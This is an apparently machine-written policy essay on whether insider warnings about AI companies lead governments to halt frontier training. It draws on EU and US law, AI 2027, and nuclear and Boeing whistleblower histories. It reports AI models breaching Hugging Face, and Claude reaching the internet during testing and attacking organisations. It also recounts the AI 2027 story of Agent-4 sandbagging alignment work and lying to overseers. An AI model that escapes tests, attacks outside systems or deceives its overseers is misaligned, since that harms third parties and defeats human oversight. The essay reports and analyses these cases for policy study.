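# Insider warnings and whistleblowing as triggers for government intervention in AI development

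## Insider disclosures and the steps to a halt in AI training

In debates about AI policy, an insider is a current or former employee, contractor or outside evaluator who has non-public knowledge of an AI company's models or practices. Since 2023, several insiders have publicly warned that the companies building the most capable systems are taking dangerous risks. The question is whether such warnings could lead a government to restrict or stop frontier training, the training of models at or beyond the highest capability yet reached.

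In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Neither event had led to an order to stop training by early December 2026.

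### Five kinds of disclosure

An insider disclosure is any act by which an insider tells others about a danger or wrongdoing. The form of the disclosure limits what officials can later do with the information.

An insider who resigns and publishes a statement gives up a salary and often shares in the company, which is some evidence of sincerity. The statement usually conveys expressed concern, meaning the insider's judgement that something is dangerous, without records that others can check. The public learns that a well-placed person is worried, but much less about what specific models did. The insider's knowledge also starts to go out of date once they leave.

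Outsiders find it harder to dismiss a warning as one person's grievance when it comes in an open letter signed by people from several companies. But every signatory has to accept the wording, and confidentiality agreements bind many of them, so open letters tend to make general claims. The right-to-warn letter, for example, sets out four principles for how companies should treat critics but doesn't describe any particular model or test.

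A leak can include internal records, such as test results, memos or messages, that others can check without trusting the insider. The company can still argue that the leaker released only a selection of the records. The leaker risks a lawsuit, and the records may contain details that help a rival or an attacker.

An insider who testifies before a legislature or a court answers someone else's questions. A witness under oath faces a penalty for lying, and a committee can follow up a vague claim by asking for the record behind it. However, insiders can't normally call a hearing themselves, and legislators seldom have the authority to give a company an order, though they can pass a law, which takes longer.

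A confidential report goes to a regulator, another authority or the company's own board. It can include trade secrets and technical detail that nobody should publish, and whistleblower statutes in some jurisdictions forbid the employer to retaliate. But it creates no public pressure, and if the recipient does nothing, outsiders may never learn of it.

### The ladder of intervention

People who disagree about whether insider warnings "work" often have different government responses in mind. The mildest is an inquiry, in which officials or legislators ask questions that the company may decline to answer. In 2018, Christopher Wylie, who had worked at the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, risked liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements by describing how the firm had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial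 Intelligence*, credits his account with triggering a series of federal inquiries.

The next rung is compulsory information, where the state demands documents or answers and can punish a refusal. New legal duties rank above that, such as a duty to test models for dangerous abilities or to report accidents. A blocked release is higher still, and keeps a particular model off the market or takes it away from customers. The top rung is halted training, an order not to begin or continue a training run. In the strict sense, an intervention is a binding act of a state towards an AI company, so interventions start at compulsory information. The rungs are ordered by how tightly the state constrains the company, and a government can skip some of them.

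Power to block a model's release falls well short of power to halt its training. A company builds a frontier model in stages: a long pre-training run on vast amounts of data, further training to shape the model's behaviour, testing, often a period of use by its own staff, and then release. A power over release applies only at the final stage, when the model already exists. By then, staff can use it to help build its successor, and a thief can copy it. The model can also do damage during tests, which a ban on sales does not prevent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

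Blocking a model's release indirectly discourages training, since a company that expects no customers has less reason to pay for the training run. But this pressure is weak. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out in an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that a provider can tell the regulator it has shut one model down and is now using a different one.

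### Which rungs existing law reaches

The European Union has more explicit powers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks, and places extra duties on the providers of the most advanced ones. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026. It may require documents and information from a provider (Article 91). The AI Office may evaluate a model, and the Commission may demand access to it, including its source code (Article 92). The Commission may also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability on the market, or withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). The Act calls these demands "requests", but a company that ignores one or supplies misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

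EU law can compel companies to provide information and can block a model's release, but lawyers disagree about how far it applies to training. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, concludes that the Act does not cover pre-training or later training before any deployment, internal or external. The Commission, however, told Soares that a provider's duties to assess and reduce risk run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

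Even if the Commission is right, a duty that applies during training does not give it the power to stop training. Article 93 lists restriction, withdrawal and recall, all of which concern the market. The only possible basis for a halt is the article's clause on mitigation measures, which the Commission can use once an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A bold regulator might argue that suspending a training run is a mitigation measure, but the company would almost certainly contest that in court.

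The European Commission has acted cautiously so far. It says it prefers to start with technical dialogue with providers and to use formal powers where dialogue falls short. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarises reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents after the summer's breaches, and that the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and, Stanciuc reports, preparing formal investigations that might open that month or in January. The companies' own announcements, rather than an insider's disclosure, prompted these steps.

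The US executive relies on broader and vaguer powers, and it used one of them quickly in June 2026. On the 12th, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that tells a single company it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic cut off both models for every customer, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), so the order had the same effect as blocking a release. The government did not publish the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* could cite only Anthropic's statement that it was based on "national security authorities",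 which were not specified.

The clause about foreign employees brought the order closer to restricting training than any recall under the AI Act would, because researchers can hardly improve a model they are not allowed to access. Still, as Anthropic and outside lawyers have described it, the order concerned two existing models and left the company free to train others. About two weeks later, the department dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

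Emergency and procurement powers are less direct. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so it is poorly suited to a purely domestic training run. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to prioritise defence orders and collect information from industry. The Biden administration used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on very large training runs, but President Trump later rescinded the order. The government can also refuse a company contracts or attach conditions to them, which costs the company money but does not prohibit any of its activities.

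Officials have signalled that they will stretch such tools. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that Trump's executive order on AI rests on broad discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. By October the White House also had an unpublished framework, which Conner (2026) calls de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, and there was no public account of which models it covered. With this discretion, an official persuaded by an insider's warning can act within days, but no legal threshold obliges an unpersuaded official to act.

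None of these laws explicitly authorizes the government to stop a training run. A bipartisan bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", as Law360 reported in *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

### What counts as a trigger

A necessary cause is one without which the outcome could not have happened. Some legal power over access to models was necessary for the June order, because without it the Commerce Department could only have asked. A sufficient cause brings about the outcome by itself. If a statute required a regulator to suspend training whenever a model escaped its test environment, each escape would be sufficient for a halt. Disclosures are hardly ever sufficient, because officials can still choose whether to act. An accelerating cause hastens an outcome that would have happened anyway.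 The EU's enforcement powers started in August 2026 on a timetable that legislators had already fixed, and the AI Office would probably have questioned OpenAI and Anthropic eventually. The summer's breaches probably made it do so sooner.

A trigger is an event without which an intervention would not have come when it did, even if other causes were also needed. An event that only sped up the intervention can qualify, though the claim is modest if it moved the date by a week. Timing can matter a great deal for AI because a training run lasts weeks or months, and an order that arrives half a year earlier may stop a run that would otherwise have finished.

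Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given event, so claims about triggers depend on indirect evidence: whether officials had already drafted the measure, what reasons they gave at the time, and whether something else happened in the same week.

### Five steps from a danger to a decision

For a disclosure to lead to intervention in time, an insider has to learn of a danger and speak about it, and other people have to believe the insider. The disclosure also has to reach officials who have powers they can use, and those officials have to act before the harm occurs.

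Policy on whistleblowing mostly concerns the decision to speak. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expect clear protections to bring out information that developers do not publish. To act on a disclosure, an agency needs more than a legal text. It also needs staff who can read a technical report and superiors who will back them. The speed of responses varies widely. Anthropic switched its models off within about a day of the Commerce Department's letter, whereas the Commission was still reading replies about five months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

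Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. They are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose that the steps have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, each on the condition that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the whole chain holds is their product:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0336, or about 3%.

| Step | Illustrative probability | Chance for the whole chain if this step were certain |
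|---|---|---|
| An insider learns of the danger | 0.8 | 4.2% |
| The insider speaks | 0.7 | 4.8% |
| Others believe the insider | 0.5 | 6.7% |
| The disclosure reaches officials with a usable power | 0.4 | 8.4% |
| They act before harm | 0.3 | 11.2% |

On these numbers, a whistleblower law that made every informed insider speak would raise the overall chance of a halt from about 3% to about 5%. If officials were certain to act, it would rise to 11%. The weakest step offers the most room for improvement, and here that step is government action.

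One change can also affect several steps. If the insider brings documents, the chance of being believed might rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance of timely action from 0.3 to 0.45, because officials now have evidence to show a court. The overall probability becomes about 8%. But copying documents is riskier than voicing a worry. If that risk halves the share of insiders who come forward, the overall probability falls to 4%, only slightly higher than it was without documents.

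Additional insiders raise the chance of a halt less than they would if their chances were independent, because they all face the same officials and the same laws. With independent chances of 3.36% each, at least one of ten insiders would succeed about 29% of the time. If the last two steps instead hold for everyone or for no one, that figure falls to just under 12%. Even with a hundred insiders it could not exceed 12%, the product of the probabilities of those two steps (0.4 × 0.3).

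Four views of insider warnings differ mainly over where this chain breaks. People who think insiders can move governments before a disaster expect it to hold when a credible specialist reaches an authority that can already give orders. Their strongest example is nuclear power, where regulators could shut a plant. Those who think warnings count only after a disaster expect officials to fail to act even when they believe the warning and have the legal power to respond. Drawing on aviation, they argue that officials act after a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that puts the problem on the political agenda. The earlier warning is then used to show who knew.

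A third group relies on internal records and takes tobacco as its model. It expects the records to convince people eventually, through lawsuits and legislation, and to lead to new powers for officials. But courts and parliaments take years to act, which is too slow to halt a training run.

Sceptics of insider alarm think the process should stop at the step where others decide whether to believe the warning. Their argument depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If AI companies employ many people who already feared the technology when they joined, some will resign in alarm whether or not a particular model is dangerous, so the ratio for a resignation is close to one. Sceptics also doubt the first step, because an insider may hold a sincere opinion about the future without having learned anything that outsiders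 do not know.

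## The view that insiders can move governments before a disaster

People who expect insider warnings to work think an insider who speaks early enough can bring about a halt before anyone gets hurt, even if officials don't start watching AI companies closely. Governments see little of frontier training for themselves, and a legislator who wants to know how an unreleased model behaved in recent tests generally has to ask the company. On this view, that is less of an obstacle than it seems, because legislators do little inspecting in any field. They wait for complaints, and act when a complaint is credible and somebody has a remedy ready.

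### Fire alarms and ready proposals

The idea of the waiting legislator comes from McCubbins and Schwartz (1984). *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* distinguished two ways for the US Congress to supervise federal agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems on its own initiative. Its methods include reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up a system through which citizens and interest groups can monitor agencies, and responds when they complain.

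As McCubbins later explained in *Abdication or Delegation?*, politicians have good reasons to wait for an alarm rather than patrol for problems. Waiting takes none of their time. A complaint shows that some voters care about the problem, so fixing it earns credit, whereas a problem found on patrol may interest nobody. Legislators also don't have to master the technical details. They need only enough information to infer whether an agency is serving their interests, though they still have to judge whether that information is accurate.

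The theory concerns Congress and its agencies. Applying it to AI puts a company in the agency's place, which changes who can raise the alarm. Federal agencies have to announce new policies in advance, take comments and address the evidence explicitly, so affected groups can spot problems early. Outsiders can't observe a model in training in the same way. The company's own staff are best placed to complain, which is why supporters of this view care so much about protecting them from retaliation.

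A complaint also has to be believable. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that people who raise alarms have a stake in the outcome and may not be credible. Drawing on a model by Arthur Lupia and McCubbins, she says Congress might believe a source that has made a sacrifice, would be punished for lying, or is known to want the same things as Congress. An insider who resigns gives up a job, and one who testifies under oath can be punished for lying, but shared preferences are harder to establish. Bawn expects the groups on either side of a regulatory dispute to hold more extreme positions than Congress does, and expects Congress to know it.

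Officials may not act on even a credible warning if they have no remedy ready. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. Occasionally the streams meet and a policy window opens, usually for a short time. Advocates who already have a proposal can then push it through, while those who only start drafting at that point are often too late. A disaster or a change of government can open a window, and supporters of early warning add that a well-timed disclosure can too.

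Together, the two theories predict that a warning will lead to intervention when a credible insider reaches an authority that has both the power to act and a finished proposal. If the authority lacks either, or doesn't want to use them, they predict that the warning will end in a hearing or an internal review.

### A leaked memo in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, gives the most detailed account of how this might happen in AI. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and signed the right-to-warn letter. The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which by September 2027 depends on a model called Agent-4 for its research. An older model finds that copies of Agent-4 with random noise added do better on some alignment tasks (work on making AI systems follow their developers' intentions). Noise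 should make a model worse, so the result suggests that Agent-4 has been underperforming on purpose.

The safety researchers circulate an internal memo asking the company to shelve the model. Managers hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas administration officials, executives and researchers. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government employees, and the worried researchers brief it on the case for ending all internal use of Agent-4. The story splits into two endings, depending on whether the committee votes 6–4 to carry on or 6–4 to slow down.

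Every step depends on an assumption that a critic could reject. First, the danger has to leave evidence that somebody can record, though according to a footnote in the story it is "very plausible" that such scheming would go undetected. The leak also has to contain more than expressions of concern. In the story, the newspaper cites test results on bioweapons, persuasion and the automation of office work as well as the signs of misalignment, so readers who don't care about rogue AI have other reasons to be alarmed.

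The politics also have to be favourable. When the story breaks, AI already does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, unemployment has risen by one percentage point in a year, and the public distrusts the technology. The White House has been growing nervous for months, so in Kingdon's terms the policy window is already half open before the leak.

Officials in AI 2027 can also act easily, because the government has had a contract with OpenBrain since 2026 and can create the committee by amending it, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. But the company shares control of the committee, which makes the arrangement weaker than a binding order. If the committee has ten members, the two endings differ by two people's votes. AI 2027 attributes the vote for a slowdown to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are present in the other ending too.

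Even the hopeful ending contains no general halt to frontier training. The committee first cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate. OpenBrain then brings in several dozen outside researchers, and shuts the model down only after they catch the copies telling contradictory lies. It then trains a safer, less capable replacement. The president uses the Defense Production Act to stop the projects of OpenBrain's five closest American competitors, but does so to protect OpenBrain's lead. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. According to another footnote, this works politically and legally because the competitors' leaders cooperate and don't sue.

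*AI 2027* describes a coherent path from a leak to a slowdown, but gives little reason to think it likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of the scenario guesswork, and they first wrote the ending in which the warning fails. They have since moved their forecast for superintelligence to 2034, in an update covered by the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

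Their policy advice has also moved away from relying on a leaker. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China agree on a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kokotajlo called for companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outside groups could check their work. With that much disclosure, a government would no longer have to wait for an employee to leak a memo to a newspaper.

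### Dissent inside the nuclear industry

In nuclear power, the view's main historical case, insiders spoke out before any major American accident.

Dissent over reactor safety began inside the government. Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Its critics focused on the emergency core cooling system, which floods a reactor with water if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, much of the emergency water escaped before it reached the simulated core. At AEC hearings that began in January 1972, some of the commission's staff and scientists from its national laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations used to show that the systems would work. The AEC tightened its criteria at the end of 1973 and kept licensing reactors. In 1974 Congress split the agency and gave safety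 regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

A near miss followed in March 1975, when a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled many safety systems, including one reactor's emergency cooling. Operators used other means to keep the core covered with water, and nobody died.

On 13 January 1976 Robert Pollard, who coordinated the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing review of the Indian Point 3 reactor north of New York City, resigned. The commission's chairman, William Anders, learned of it minutes later from the CBS journalist Mike Wallace, who was interviewing him on film. CSIT Newsletter's *News, notes, & comment* (1976) quoted Pollard as explaining that he could not "in conscience remain silent" about the dangers. He called the Indian Point plants "an accident waiting to happen",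 according to Time's *Science*. Charles Luce, the chairman of the utility that built them, replied that the plants had run for twelve years without harming the public.

A week after the resignation, the NRC (1976) announced that two senior officials would investigate. It complained that it was still trying to get more specific allegations from Pollard, and maintained that its staff had examined and resolved every issue he had raised so far. On 6 February he supplied more detail in *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* (Pollard, 1976). The report gave examples of safety problems, starting with the sealing of pipes that pass through a reactor's containment. It cited the numbered federal design criteria that applied, so other engineers could check his claims without trusting his judgement.

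In early February three managers in General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned together. Hubbard had designed control rooms, Minor had been responsible for many safety and control systems, and Bridenbaugh had headed an industry group that reviewed containment devices. Minor (1976) wrote in his resignation letter that "we cannot prevent major accidents or acts of sabotage" and that waste storage was also unsafe. He told reporters that the Browns Ferry fire had shaken him.

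The three announced they would campaign full time for Proposition 15, an initiative on California's June ballot to restrict nuclear power. Time's *Environment* found nobody who doubted their sincerity but reported several reasons for caution. They had offered no new arguments at their press conference. General Electric denied that they had ever raised broad concerns with management, though the engineers said they had told their superiors of their doubts. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a group devoted to strengthening human relationships and reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes might have "sensitized" them to nuclear hazards. A legislator could use that membership to discount their warning in the way Bawn describes, as coming from people with stronger preferences than Congress had.

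Congress nevertheless responded within weeks. Senator John Pastore, the chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, invited all four engineers to testify on 18 February. According to Nader's *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, he had been the Senate's leading supporter of atomic power for two decades, so he was unlikely to be looking for an excuse to attack the industry. The committee also pressed the government's experts. The chairman of the NRC's statutory advisory committee on reactor safety answered written follow-up questions in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony* (Moeller, 1976).

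The federal response went no further. When a letter demanded an immediate shutdown of the plants, the NRC replied that a task force was looking into Pollard's allegations, according to an NRC (2010) file summary. On 31 March the NRC (1976) told Benjamin Gilman, a congressman from New York, that the task force had finished and found that each of Pollard's technical subjects had received adequate consideration. The agency reached the same conclusion about the concerns of the three General Electric engineers. It had asked its advisory committee for an independent examination, but the NRC's own staff were the first to judge Pollard's complaint about the agency.

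The finding may have been right. The agency pointed out that it was already keeping the oldest Indian Point reactor shut until the owner made safety improvements, so it did sometimes use its powers. The other two reactors ran until 2020 and 2021 without the disaster that Pollard feared, although a plant that is too risky can also avoid disaster by luck.

### California's moratorium

Some Californians opposed nuclear power long before the resignations. *Battle for Bodega Bay* (Wellock, 1992) traces the Sierra Club's involvement to 1958, when an anonymous correspondent wrote to a club official about the plans of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). PG&E never built its plant at Bodega Head. By 1976 the state had three nuclear plants in operation, four under construction and 24 planned, according to *Special Report*, a newspaper account of the Proposition 15 campaign.

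The initiative would have restricted existing plants as well as new ones. According to *Nuclear Power Plants*, the official ballot summary, existing plants would have to cut their output to 60% of the licensed level after a year unless the federal cap on accident liability was lifted or waived. After five years, they would have to cut output by a further 10% a year unless two-thirds of the legislature confirmed that their safety and waste systems worked. The text specifically named emergency core cooling, a safety system that AEC staff had questioned four years earlier. This is probably the clearest example of insiders' technical doubts influencing a proposed law.

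Six days before the vote on Proposition 15, the legislature enacted three milder bills. They barred new plants until the federal government had identified a technology for reprocessing used fuel rods and approved a demonstrated means of disposing of high-level waste. They also ordered a study of building reactors underground. Existing plants were exempt. On 8 June voters rejected the proposition by two to one. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) suggests that the new laws may have persuaded undecided voters that harsher restrictions were premature. Opponents also had more money to spend, about $7 million against the supporters' $1 million. The utility PG&E concluded in its own analysis, *California's Proposition 15*, that voters had found the measure too drastic and that the campaign for it was badly run.

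The laws that passed looked moderate, but they could stop new construction indefinitely because reprocessing and permanent disposal were years away. PG&E and another utility sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal government controls nuclear safety, while states decide whether a power plant is needed and worth its cost. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the waste-disposal moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). According to Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (1983), the decision was unanimous and surprised many observers.

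Justice White's opinion for the Court, which FindLaw reproduces, rejected the argument that a state may forbid new nuclear plants until the federal government has satisfied the state's safety concerns. California's moratorium survived because the state had argued that, without a place to put the waste, reactors might have to close and their costs would be unpredictable. The Court accepted this economic reason and declined to investigate the legislators' real motives. If California had openly based the ban on the engineers' fear of a major accident, the Court would almost certainly have struck it down.

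### How much the resignations added

The resignations almost certainly triggered the federal hearings and the NRC's internal reviews. Pollard's complaint gave the NRC a reason to set up its task force, and Pastore built the February session around the four engineers. On the ladder of government responses, the federal response counts as an inquiry.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) continued to license reactors. In 1977 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked it to stop until it had determined that a method of permanent waste disposal existed, which was nearly the condition that California had written into law a year earlier. The NRC refused, on the grounds that work on disposal was progressing and plants could store waste in the meantime. California and the NRC had the same warnings on record but made opposite decisions within about a year, because they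 had different aims and the law allowed them to consider different questions.

A federal pause came only after an accident. On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC stopped issuing new operating licences for nearly a year and ordered changes to operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. Critics dispute how deep the reform went. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, found that some "high priority" safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. Even this limited response went further than anything the agency had done in 1976.

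The three engineers' influence in California is harder to judge, because Proposition 15 was already heading for the ballot when they resigned from General Electric to campaign for it. The Supreme Court described it as the initiative "out of which" the waste-disposal law arose. Legislators had a strong reason to offer voters something milder whether or not the engineers resigned. They also faced a practical problem, since used fuel was piling up in storage pools designed for short-term use.

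The publicity did not win over voters either. RAND's *Evaluating nuclear power* found that two-thirds of the public supported continued nuclear development through 1978 and had voted accordingly.

The legislature's official reasons don't show whether the resignations influenced it. A committee report described the waste problem as "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". But the legislators knew that federal law might override a state safety rule, so they had a strong incentive to write about costs even if the resignations had frightened them. The engineers most likely made an existing campaign more credible and a compromise somewhat easier to pass, but the evidence is too weak to call their resignations the moratorium's trigger.

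Defenders of the view can reply that this is the wrong test, and cite California's law as evidence that governments don't act only after a disaster. California had 24 nuclear plants planned when it stopped approving new ones, four months after the resignations and three years before Three Mile Island. The Browns Ferry fire had caused alarm but killed no one. The law also affected the industry. A federal trial court found that the laws had made further investment in nuclear plants "an unreasonable risk" for the utilities, which would revive their plans if the courts struck the laws down. One engineer sued over the moratorium after losing his job when a proposed plant was abandoned.

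The ban has also lasted 50 years, and the Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' *AB 2647* (2026) still lists it as existing law. The bill would leave the ban in place and, according to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), order a study of what new nuclear plants could contribute.

The engineers' influence continued after they resigned. When the moratorium reached the Supreme Court, the justices cited an affidavit by Bridenbaugh on the shortage of storage space for used fuel. He had left General Electric seven years earlier with a broad warning about nuclear power, but his affidavit addressed a narrow technical problem and supported the one argument that could save the law.

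This reply shows that a precautionary halt is possible without a major accident. It also fits the two theories' prediction, since the warnings led to law where a legislature had a proposal ready and some power to enact it, and to hearings and reviews where the regulator was content with its own work. But California may have given up less by halting than it appears. Reactors were getting more expensive, and American utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. When the Supreme Court ruled in 1983, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban", which *States in Energy Regulation* (1983) cites. A legislature can more easily prohibit something that companies are losing interest in.

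The moratorium is a close model for a halt to AI training in one respect. It stopped new construction but left existing plants alone, much as a government might forbid new training runs while people keep using current models. All four reactors under construction in 1976 opened in the 1980s.

The timing applies less well to AI. The courts found that a nuclear plant took 12 to 14 years to plan and build, so a law passed four months after a warning was early. An AI training run could start and finish in those four months. A state can also block a reactor by refusing the site, but an AI company barred from training in California could rent computers in Texas. To prevent this, a state would have to write a ban that applies wherever the company trains, then defend that reach in court.

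## The view that warnings count only after a disaster

People who hold this view expect officials to act only after a focusing event, a sudden harm that everyone can see. They note that the federal nuclear regulator paused reactor licensing only after Three Mile Island, and they treat California, which stopped approving reactors before any major accident, as an exception. If they are right, an AI researcher who resigns in alarm shouldn't expect a halt to training until a model has done serious damage.

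### How harm changes a warning

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters change policy and others don't. By his definition, officials and the public learn of a focusing event at almost the same time. Before a plane crashes, its manufacturer and the regulator know far more about the plane than anyone else and can settle a problem in private, which they can't do after the crash.

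Before any harm occurs, an insider's warning is also one of many. A company that builds something complicated employs thousands of engineers, and some of them are always worried about something. A regulator who receives one complaint has to work out whether the danger is real and whether it is worse than the dangers other people are reporting. A crash largely answers both questions. Investigators learn which part failed and search the files for anyone who mentioned it, so a memo that was one of hundreds becomes the explanation of the accident. The memo also becomes evidence of blame, and an official who had little to lose by ignoring it now has to defend that decision in front of a committee.

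Not every disaster has this effect. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, but according to Birkland, Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already polarised. Birkland and Schwaeble's *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* (2019) cautions that the effects of focusing events vary by time and field.

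Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list the factors in Birkland's model: media coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many people mobilise to discuss it, and their attitude towards policy. The slides also compare what witnesses told Congress. At hearings about a particular earthquake, witnesses talked mainly about disaster relief, but at other earthquake hearings they talked about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Hurricane witnesses talked about relief whether or not the hearing was about a particular hurricane. Earthquake specialists were evidently promoting prevention between disasters, so legislators had more than relief to consider when the next earthquake came.

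### Delegated oversight and MCAS

Aviation is a demanding test of this view because its regulators have strong powers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground every American aircraft of a given type within hours. If officials with that power wait for a crash, officials with weaker powers over AI companies will probably wait too.

The FAA must certify that a new aircraft design meets safety standards, but it has long delegated part of the checking to some of the manufacturer's own employees. FAA engineers used to supervise individual company engineers directly. Since 2005, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA has authorised the company as a whole and mostly overseen the company's system for checking itself. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) cites an official finding that the FAA had 25 engineers and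 technical managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing engineers who acted on the agency's behalf.

Those engineers still depended on Boeing for pay and promotion. In a company survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). AI companies run most of the safety tests on their own models. A government that relies on the results is in a similar position, but it usually has no formal say over who does the testing.

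The 737 MAX was the newest version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some situations, and Boeing wanted pilots to switch from the older 737 without expensive simulator training. So its engineers added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which made the new aircraft feel more like the old one. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down in normal flight and keep doing so after the pilots corrected it.

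Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem and cut power to the motor that moved the tail surface. FAA guidance assumes this takes four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". At least six internal documents mentioned the test, but Boeing later found no record of telling the FAA. In 2016 the agency approved Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

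Curtis Ewbank and other engineers recommended a system that calculates airspeed from independent data and could have helped expose a faulty sensor. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have required more pilot training. Ewbank, who left Boeing in protest in 2015, told the Senate Commerce Committee that his manager had argued, "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

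### Two crashes and one grounding

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, was worried about production there and knew nothing about the flaws in MCAS. On 9 June 2018, as Boeing was raising production of the MAX from 47 aircraft a month to 52, he emailed the head of the 737 programme to say that exhausted workers were bypassing established procedures and that 38 unfinished planes stood outside. He recommended stopping the production line until workers caught up. At a meeting more than five weeks later, he said the military would stop work in such conditions. He recalls the reply as "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing didn't slow down, and Pierson retired early in August.

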